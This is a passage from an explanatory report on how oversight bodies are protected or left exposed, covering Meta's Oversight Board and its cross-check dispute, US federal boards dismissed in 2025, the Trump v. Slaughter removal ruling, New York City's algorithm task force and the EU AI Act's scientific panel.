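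Meta therefore can't stop funding the board immediately after an unwelcome ruling, but the members know that Meta will decide before long whether to pay again. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's stated purpose allows this, since it covers "one or more online platforms". But the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or to move the money to another trust, so Meta could block the board's most obvious way of continuing without it.

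### Who can remove a member

Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members with them. Since then, the board has proposed its own new members, and the trustees appoint them. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) set three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and California's agreement with OpenAI sets no term length for members of the company's safety committee.

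The board's members also have for-cause protection. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), a summary of the public consultation on the board's design, records concerns about who would hold this power, and the company gave it to the trust.

Some of the safeguards for members' tenure are weaker than they appear. Removing a member requires the approval of the "individual managers" of the trust's company and the consent of the individual trustees, but these are the same people. Renewal is supposed to be automatic for members who have done their work, but the trust agreement, which overrides the bylaws, still allows a decision not to keep a member for another term.

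The trustees are much more exposed to pressure from Meta, which appoints them and can order them to resign "with or without cause" at certain times. Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) already included such a power, for a six-month window after two years' service. Meta can now use it in the last six months of any term and also at the start of a second or later term. The published agreement gives the length of that opening window as "sixtwelve (612) months", presumably because someone changed six to twelve without deleting the six. Meta can therefore dismiss a trustee in a second or later term without a reason during a third of each three-year term if the window is six months, or half if it is twelve.

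A trustee who wants to stay therefore has some reason to please Meta. Trustees cannot take part in cases, but they help set the budget. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a reform that reduced this risk by making the board's co-chairs managers too, which gives them a say over money and strategy.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

People who have exhausted Meta's appeals process can take a case to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear, but only within limits set by the company, as Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* pointed out when the original rules appeared. A five-member panel normally decides each case. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law, and should apply it to identical posts in a similar context if it has the technical and operational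 capacity.

The process is slow. The board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, so a post can stay up or down for six months before Meta has to act. An expedited review takes at most 30 days, but the board cannot start one without Meta's agreement.

By July 2022 the board had received more than a million appeals and issued 25 binding decisions. Its recommendations on Meta's policies can affect far more people than its decisions. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days, but it can reject them.

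The board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its 2024 report, and Meta had answered 326 by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The board counts 74% of the 317 as implemented, in progress or "work Meta already does". MediaPost wrote that Meta had "implemented" about 75%, which is probably too generous, because recommendations in progress may never be implemented and those that describe existing practice didn't change what Meta does.

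### What Meta did not disclose about cross-check

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) obliges Meta to supply the information "reasonably required" for a decision. For every case, this includes the post, its history and Meta's reasons. The board can ask for more, but Meta itself decides whether that information is reasonably required and may decline if it decides it isn't. Meta may also decline for legal, technical, privacy or safety reasons.

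The most serious test of this arrangement concerned cross-check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra review before Meta acts against their posts. In 2021 the board examined Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It asked Facebook 46 questions; the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the case, and acknowledged the programme only when the board asked whether Trump's account had received special treatment. In its May ruling, the board called for more openness about cross-check. Facebook replied in June that the programme applied to only "a small number of decisions".

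That September the Wall Street Journal published internal documents, supplied by the former employee Frances Haugen, which showed that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. In October the board complained publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", saying that some of its answers had been incomplete and that at other times it had left out relevant information. Facebook conceded that its phrase about a small number of decisions could mislead, and said it had meant small relative to the millions of decisions it made every day.

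The board had asked roughly the right questions about the programme, but Facebook's answers made it sound minor, and the board learned its scale from a newspaper. The board was then in a good position to follow up, because it could embarrass Facebook without risking its members' seats or that year's budget. Facebook agreed to share documents and asked the board for a formal opinion on the whole programme.

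The board published that opinion in December 2022, after more than a year's work. Meta had told it that cross-check served human rights, but the board found that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business interests. Rule-breaking posts from users on the special lists could stay up for days awaiting review, and a decision took more than five days on average. Meta also did not show the board that it tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than ordinary moderation. If Meta had not collected that data, a right to see the company's data would not have helped the board much on this question.

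The opinion contained 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 11 in full and 15 in part. Its acceptance rate was therefore 81% if partial adoption counts and 34% if it doesn't. Meta refused to add public labels that would have shown users which accounts have this protection.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that the board wanted to know why the accounts had not been in the cross-check programme. Four years earlier, the board had worried that cross-check protected the wrong people, and the absence of these accounts suggests that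 Meta had not fully solved the problem.

### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its moderation since the board began work. It would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. It relaxed its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It would use its automated systems mainly to find severe violations, and act on most lesser ones only after a user reported them.

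The board had no vote on these changes. Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion before changing a policy but does not have to, and it did not ask for one in this case. The board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. It was much more critical in April 2025, when it published its first rulings to take account of the changes. It said Meta had announced them "hastily" and had not said publicly whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. It told Meta to assess those effects and report on them.

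In the same set of rulings, the board ordered Meta to take down three posts supporting the previous year's anti-immigrant riots in Britain, but it could not bring back fact-checking or the old rules on hateful speech. Under its charter, the board judges each decision against Meta's own policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights. So when Meta loosens a policy, it changes part of the standard the board applies in its binding rulings.

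Later in 2025 the board accepted Meta's request for an advisory opinion on whether to expand Community Notes to other countries. This gave the board some influence over how far the policy would spread, but only after Meta had adopted it in the United States.

### Generative AI and chatbots

The board's existing powers cover posts made with AI, because its authority over a post does not depend on how someone made it. In 2025 it ruled for the first time on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement. Meta called this "a notable expansion of the Board's remit", but the board was still deciding whether a single post should stay up. In 2026 the board's ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* ordered the removal of a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees, a reason that could apply equally to real footage.

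The board's authority does not appear to cover the answers Meta's chatbots give people in private conversations. The bylaws define the content under review as posts, photos, videos and comments created by users, and they exclude private messages. Meta can choose to open new features to review, and it has widened the board's work before. In 2025 it let the board examine how Meta disables whole accounts, and by June 2026 the board was raising "due process concerns" about the practice, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

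The board wants to do more on AI. AFP reported in Digital Journal (2025) that it planned to look more closely at how companies deploy AI tools. Carozza (2026) wrote in *What We're Working on Next* that the board would press for safeguards in large language models and AI agents, but that its "core mandate remains unchanged". In May 2026 the board opened a consultation on chatbots for users aged 13 to 17 (Oversight Board, *Governing Chatbots for 13*, 2026). The consultation will lead to an industry-wide white paper that no company has to follow.

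Carozza also said in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* that generative AI had led to "really preliminary" conversations with other companies. By late 2026 there was no public sign that any of them had agreed to binding review, or that Meta had given the board authority over its own chatbots or models.

### Independence within a narrow mandate

Secure funding and tenure let the board's members criticise Meta repeatedly and keep their seats. They criticised it over cross-check in 2021 and 2022, the new moderation rules in 2025 and elections in 2026. Platformer attributes the board's funding cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressure while Meta was spending heavily on AI infrastructure. No public evidence shows that a particular ruling caused them.

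The board's guarantees also made its criticism more useful, because the board could spend more than a year reviewing cross-check, publish detailed recommendations and return to the subject four years later.

A board member who feared that Meta was about to release a dangerous model could not demand the test results, because the board's right to information covers only what it needs for its cases and opinions, and a model release is neither. The board could not delay the launch with a ruling, and Meta could reject any advice it requested.

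The board cannot expand its own powers. Amending its charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board, so Meta can keep its AI models outside the board's authority for as long as it likes. A company copying the design for frontier safety could keep the trust and the protected terms almost unchanged. It would have to add a right to see test results before a release and a power to postpone the release. It would also have to make decisions much faster than the board, which can take six months over a single post.

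## US federal boards and the president's power to dismiss members

Members of US federal boards have much less security than members of Meta's Oversight Board, whom Meta's trustees can remove early only for breaking the board's code of conduct. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump began his second term, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees. Later that month, Trump removed three of the four members of a board that Congress created to oversee government surveillance. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress would find it very hard to give members of a powerful AI commission better protection.

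### The AI Safety and Security Board

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed DHS to set up an advisory board. The department gave official notice of it the following April in *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). More than 20 people joined, including civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials, but many seats went to the heads of companies that build AI or sell the chips for it. Morris (2024) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also a member.

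The board's mandate was narrower than its name suggests. The department's press release, published by SecurityInfoWatch as *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), said it would advise the secretary of homeland security, infrastructure companies and the public on using AI safely in critical infrastructure. *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* (Shepardson, 2024) listed transport companies, pipeline and power grid operators, and internet providers among the recipients of the board's recommendations. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, wanted advice on all 16 sectors that the government considers critical, from defence to food (The Record, *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*). The board could therefore advise a power company on how to use a model, but had no authority to check whether OpenAI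 had tested the model properly or to delay its release.

The chief executives were a sensible choice for this sort of advice because they knew what their products could do and could change them. They would have made poor overseers because each could see everything inside one company but had little reason to tell competitors on the board about its failures.

The board helped produce one substantial document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS published in November 2024. It divided responsibility for safety among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. For example, it recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. This division is useful when an AI system fails in a hospital and the hospital, the developer and the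 cloud provider blame one another. But the framework was voluntary, and the board did not last long enough to find out whether anyone followed it.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* records that on 20 January 2025 the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, terminated all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same day. The AI board had existed for less than nine months. In March the department announced the end of its discretionary committees, which are those that no statute requires. No statute had required the department to create the AI board, so the new administration could end it without asking Congress or giving a reason specific to the board.

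### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Two other boards that lost members that month had little to do with AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major security failures, many of them at technology companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews secret counterterrorism programmes. They are still evidence because a federal AI body would need similar powers to investigate and would face the same legal questions about who can dismiss its members, although neither board is a precedent for judging the safety of a model.

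Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work in 2022. Its members were government officials and private experts, and it published reports on serious incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. Unlike the transportation board, it could not issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to give the board a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not, so companies decided for themselves how much to tell it.

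The board could still achieve a good deal when a company cooperated. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. The board concluded in its 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published an explanation of how the hackers got in. It told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, which gave it a strong reason to answer. A company with less reason to cooperate could have refused, and the board would have had to report without its evidence.

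In late 2024 the board opened an inquiry into the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the inquiry was still under way when Huffman removed the members. In his memo, Huffman gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and did not name the board. DHInsights (2025) reported that the dismissals halted the inquiry, and there is no public sign that anyone has completed it. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could still pursue the hackers, but it is not their job to publish an account of what the companies did wrong.

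TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* found few of the dismissed members willing to comment the following week, whereas the nine people who left Axon's ethics board in 2022 issued a joint statement. The difference may be because some of the cyber board's members were federal officials and others worked for companies that do business with the government.

An incoming administration has a fair claim to choose its own advisers, and the memo invited the outgoing members to reapply. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a former participant in two of the department's committees, objects that such committees had not worked this way. Its author expected the new members to tell DHS what Trump wanted to hear. That was a prediction, but the dismissals damaged the Salt Typhoon inquiry regardless of who came next. The department could have replaced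 members as their terms ended, or let the existing ones finish the inquiry first.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The privacy board has a much firmer legal basis. It originated with the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Congress created the board in 2004 within the White House and rebuilt it in 2007 as an independent agency. It has five seats. Members serve six-year terms after Senate confirmation and can stay for up to a year longer, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

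Members have a statutory right to see the relevant records of executive agencies, including classified ones, and to interview officials. If they need evidence from someone outside the government, they can ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. Anthropic's trustees and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee have no rights to information as strong as these. The board cannot stop a surveillance programme, but its findings can persuade those with the power to do so. In January 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records lacked an adequate legal basis. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Edward Snowden's leaks had made the programme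 public before the board reviewed it.

In January 2025, Trump removed three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin, from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, remained, according to Just Security's interview with LeBlanc, *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs at least three members for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). It still had a statutory right to see classified programmes, but it could no longer vote to open an inquiry or publish a report.

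LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. The statute does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, so to win, they must persuade the courts both that Congress intended such a limit and that the Constitution allows it.

Both sides base their reading of the statute on the changes Congress made in 2007. The original law said that members served "at the pleasure of the President", and Congress removed those words. Eleven lawmakers told the appeals court that Congress had placed the board outside the White House's control and expanded its duties to Congress, and that removal without cause would undo those reforms, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025). The Justice Department answered that Congress was unlikely to have limited removal without saying so when it was rewriting so much of the statute, as reported in MLex's *US DOJ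 tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The department's reading is closer to the text, but the lawmakers explain the purpose better, because a president who can dismiss the board at any time can avoid its scrutiny.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on 21 May 2025. He found that the board's structure and function implied a limit on the president's power to remove members, and declared the dismissals void. But on 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. In October it took the case off its calendar to wait for the decision in *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

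The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026, but the two dismissed members' appeal was apparently still open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with them. By then they had been out of office for about 22 months, or 31% of a six-year term. Even if they win, the government will have operated without their scrutiny during that time.

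### From Myers to Slaughter

The Constitution describes how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only way it mentions to remove them is impeachment. The Supreme Court has developed the other rules on dismissal in four main steps over a century.

President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with the president. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who act for him.

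Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without stating any of the permitted causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that Congress could protect the commission's members from dismissal without cause because it considered their work partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Congress then gave similar protections to members of many other multimember agencies.

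In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend the *Humphrey's* exception to an agency with a single director. It left the exception in place for bodies with several members, and three justices in the majority suggested that Congress could solve the bureau's problem by replacing its director with such a body.

In *Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner whom Trump had dismissed in 2025. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the modern commission is executive because it issues rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and decides cases against them, and sues on behalf of the United States.

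The decision strictly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service considers them on "precarious legal footing". The day after the ruling, the Court declined to hear the appeal of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of civil servants. That left in place the D.C. Circuit's decision upholding her removal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported.

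### What protection is left for an AI commission

A future Congress might want a commission that licenses advanced models, sets testing rules and fines companies that break them. The Court treats these tasks as executive because they carry out a law against private companies. The president could therefore dismiss the commission's members for any reason, including refusing to approve a friendly company's model. The commission would probably survive a court challenge, because courts usually strike out only the protection against dismissal and leave the rest of the statute in place. Congress might then have given the president a power it meant for independent experts.

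Congress has other designs to choose from, but most of the protected ones are weak.

| Design | Could its members have protection from the president? |
|---|---|
| Commission that licenses models, writes binding rules or fines developers | Almost certainly not |
| Board that only investigates and reports to Congress | Possibly, but the courts have not settled it |
| Office within Congress, like the Government Accountability Office | Yes, but it could not enforce the law |
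| Advisory committee within a department | Possibly by statute, but members usually serve at the appointing official's discretion |
| State agency | Yes, if state law provides it |

The second design is the most promising federal one. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that an agency exercising no executive power need not answer to the president, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The Court also cited an earlier case that distinguished lawsuits from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate.

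But an AI board would need to see test results that companies would rather keep private, and it is unclear how far it could go to get them. Suppose it demanded OpenAI's internal logs after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If it wanted them only for a report to Congress, it could fairly argue that it was assisting Congress. If it wanted them to establish whether OpenAI had broken the law, it would look more like the FTC, which the Court called executive partly because it investigates businesses. A power to fine OpenAI for refusing, or to order it to suspend its tests, would almost certainly put the board under the president's control. A federal body that can order a company to stop therefore probably can't have members who are protected from removal.

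The privacy board is close to the line between the two. It makes no rules for companies and brings no lawsuits, which helps LeBlanc and Felten's case. But it is part of the executive branch and advises the president as well as Congress. The government also argued that the board wields executive power, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, before Judge Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (order of 29 May 2025). A ruling for the two men on the constitutional question would help an AI board that investigates and reports. A ruling based only on the wording of the 2007 statute would have little bearing on such a board, because Congress could write an explicit protection into the new law. The D.C. Circuit was also weighing removals at two little-known boards on 17 November, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover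 of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

The Federal Reserve is unlikely to serve as a model for AI boards. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal in *Trump v. Cook*. Roberts wrote both majority opinions, as the National Constitution Center noted. The exception relies on a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the first national banks, which presidents never fully controlled, and AI regulation has no comparable history.

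A commission's staff may also be vulnerable to dismissal. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom someone else appoints, such as a commission's head of model testing. Justice Gorsuch noted that in 2026 the government moved tens of thousands more positions into a category without the usual civil service protection. Lower courts are still working through such cases. In December a judge let a dismissed immigration judge challenge the president's claim that the Constitution authorized the dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Commissioners could not rely on model testers to report unwelcome results if the testers could lose their jobs over them.

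Congress could also make an agency harder for the president to control without protecting its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. After the 2025 dismissals, the FTC had two commissioners left. A quorum of three would have stopped it from acting until the Senate confirmed another commissioner, which would have given the Senate some influence over the president's choice.

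This would work against a president who wants the agency to act, but it would be useless or even harmful against one who wants it to do nothing. The privacy board already had a quorum of three, which allowed Trump to disable it by removing three members. A president who opposed AI regulation could do the same to an AI commission and leave its seats empty. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the remaining members continue investigations already under way and requiring a quorum only for new rules and penalties.

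*Slaughter* does not affect state bodies, because it concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California could give members of an AI commission fixed terms and protection from dismissal without cause if its own constitution allowed this. The state's attorney general, who supervises the agreement on OpenAI's safety committee, is elected and cannot be dismissed by the president. Congress could still pass a law overriding state rules on AI.

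### Accountability to a president, or independence from one

The majority bases its case for removal at will on accountability. If several officials protected from removal share a decision, each can blame the others, and voters cannot dismiss any of them. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In the majority's view, if the president can remove officials at will, the public knows who is responsible for an agency's mistakes and can vote against the president, or the president's party, at the next election.

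This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. A licensing commission could block a valuable medical system or let a dangerous model through, and either decision might affect millions of people who never chose its members. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise wanted identifiable people to be accountable when a supervisor fails. The majority added that protected agencies are still subject to political pressure. They have to please the members of Congress who set their budgets, and companies can lobby a committee chair if they cannot lobby the president.

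Slaughter proposed that courts accept reasonable limits on removal. The majority thought this test would not really constrain Congress, which might then protect the leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department from dismissal, leaving an elected president with little control over the government. The majority also said the dissent offered little by way of an alternative test, although the dissent pointed to 140 years in which Congress and presidents had used such limits without that loss of control.

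Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two other justices, argued that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office, and gave nuclear energy, consumer products and chemical hazards as examples. Voters also can't easily punish a president for one bad safety decision, since they have to judge the president's whole record at once. The dissent repeated a point from *Humphrey's*, that someone who keeps a job only as long as another person wishes cannot be relied on to oppose that person. ABA Journal described the FTC dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists, which is the sort of pressure the old protections were meant to prevent.

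Gorsuch agreed with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it believed that no president would control them, but one person now controls them all. Gorsuch described how a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but then face a new rule from a second, a hearing before a third and a prosecution for an offence that a fourth has just defined. An AI developer would be in the same position if a president could also decide which models receive a licence.

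His remedy is for the courts to return those powers to Congress and to judges, rather than to restore the protections. Congress would struggle to take the powers back without the courts. It can grant a power by simple majority, but the president can veto a bill to take it back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. Anyone drafting a law for an AI commission should therefore give it only powers they would trust a president they oppose to use.

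The accountability argument is strongest for a commission that regulates companies and much weaker for a board that watches the executive branch, because the president then controls both the programme and its overseers. Voters cannot punish a president for misusing a secret programme if the president has dismissed the board most likely to tell them about it. The same problem would affect a board that reviews AI systems used by the military or the intelligence agencies. The majority would leave that work to Congress, whose committees can hold hearings. Those committees can be effective, but they have many other duties, and the president's party often controls them.

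### Federal AI advisory bodies in late 2026

The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis than the DHS board had, because Congress provided for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Its first members took office in 2022. The secretary of commerce appoints members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. They advise the president and the government's AI coordination office on subjects such as research, competitiveness, the workforce and the use of AI in law enforcement. They have no authority over developers and cannot demand a company's test results.

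A statute requires the committee, so a secretary cannot lawfully abolish it with a memo. But an administration can leave seats unfilled, call few meetings or ignore the members' advice. It is unclear how active the committee was in late 2026. The DHS board has no known successor, and there is no public sign that the Cyber Safety Review Board has resumed its work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the government's technical work on advanced models. The centre can learn more from testing a model than an advisory committee can from a few meetings a year, but it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. If the centre's staff disagreed with the White House about a model, there would be no independent federal AI board to hear the staff's case.

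## Rights to demand information in New York City and the European Union

In 2018 New York City set up a task force to study the algorithms its own agencies used, then refused its members' requests for a list of those algorithms. This suggests that an advisory body with no right to information, such as the National AI Advisory Committee in Washington, may struggle to learn even about the government that created it. The European Union's scientific panel, which started work in 2026, is in a stronger position. Its members cannot order a company to hand over documents themselves, but they can ask the European Commission to do so, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

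### New York's task force

New York City's agencies use automated decision systems, software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) described how the children's services agency uses it to assess risks to children and the corrections department uses it to classify inmates. In December 2017 the City Council passed a bill to have a task force study these systems, and the bill became Local Law 49 of 2018. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Detecting and Mitigating Potential Bias in Automated Decision Systems* (2019), the law called for criteria to identify such systems, and to evaluate and correct decisions that disproportionately affect people by age, race, gender or religion.

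An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies disclose their source code, but the council dropped this duty, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). One argument for dropping it was that publishing code can expose a supplier's trade secrets, but the council did not replace it with any power for the task force to demand information. In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) called its work advisory. The law did not oblige agencies to follow the task force's recommendations, and it excused them from disclosures that would, for example, endanger public safety or reveal proprietary information.

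The task force's members, who included city officials and outsiders, worked unpaid for 18 months. Some publicly accused the city of withholding information. An April 2019 report by The Verge, copied on TechYes, describes a council hearing held almost a year after the mayor announced the task force, at which officials could not name one system for it to study. The city replied that specific examples were coming. The exceptions in the law might justify keeping a police tool's code secret, but they hardly justify withholding the names of all the systems in use.

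The task force published its report in November 2019. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the task force concluded that there were no quick answers on fairness and accountability, or even on what counts as an automated decision system. The missing list helps explain this. Whether the definition should include a spreadsheet that ranks buildings for inspection, for example, depends partly on how many agencies use spreadsheets this way and what they do with the rankings, and the members had no means of finding that out.

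According to StateScoop's summary, the report's first recommendation was a central structure in City Hall to guide agencies in managing their systems. Mayor Bill de Blasio also created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the officer had no guarantee of getting a full list of systems and that the city had not yet budgeted for the job. The new officer could therefore have faced the same problem as the task force.

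That December, outside researchers published their own account, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019). They wrote it before the official report came out, so it does not review that report's findings. According to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019), it described the task force's work with the public less favourably than the official report did and suggested more urgent policy changes. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, who edited the researchers' account, told CityLab that the new post was an effort by the city "to seem like they did something" (Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019)). The researchers were free to criticise the city, but they had no right to inspect its systems either.

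The city eventually started listing its systems under Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. In February 2023, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report some of their uses of AI, but there were no rules on how they used it. The list also depends on each agency recognising and declaring its own tools, so an agency that reads the definition narrowly can leave some out.

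### Choosing the European panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a department called the AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 68* of the act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel's main task is to warn of systemic risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety or fundamental rights. It also helps develop tests and advises on which models should face the strictest rules.

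The Commission was slow to appoint the panel. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the 60 members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). That was only two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works, limits it to 60 members, with no more than three from any one European country. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission's published list has 49 members who are nationals of these countries and 11 from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán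 Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel has far more technical expertise than Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but some of that expertise comes from working with the companies it watches. Hjalmar Wijk of METR helped investigate OpenAI's agents on the company's premises. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has a pilot agreement with OpenAI. During their terms, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule leaves room for judgement, because an agreement between OpenAI and a nonprofit isn't a personal contract with the nonprofit's staff.

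Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who have seen how these companies test their models. The Commission can instead assign a particular task to a member who has no connection to the company. Members must publicly declare their interests and update the declarations when their circumstances change. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have no comparable duty under the California memorandum, although several have business ties to OpenAI or its market.

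### Tenure, pay and staff

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. It may end a term early if a member resigns, loses their independence, fails to declare an interest or breaks confidentiality. Giving unwelcome advice is not a listed ground, and Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone. Congress can probably no longer give members of a powerful federal commission this kind of for-cause protection. However, the protection covers only the current term. The regulation sets no criteria for renewal, so a member who wants a second term has some reason to avoid displeasing the Commission.

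Pay creates a similar dependence. The Commission pays members who act as rapporteur (the person who leads a task) or as one of two contributors, but only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who drafts a warning on their own initiative would apparently not be paid. Most members have salaries elsewhere and can afford this, but a serious technical warning might take weeks of work.

The European panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run its secretariat, and the panel can adopt or change its rules of procedure only in agreement with them. DeepMind Health's panel, by contrast, could hire outside experts without the company's approval. The European panel has a lot of expertise, but it can't independently pay anyone to apply that expertise full-time.

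### From suspicion to alert

The panel's strongest formal step is a qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU or meets the conditions for the act's strictest rules, for example because its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Requiring only suspicion is sensible because members can't prove much before somebody examines the company's files.

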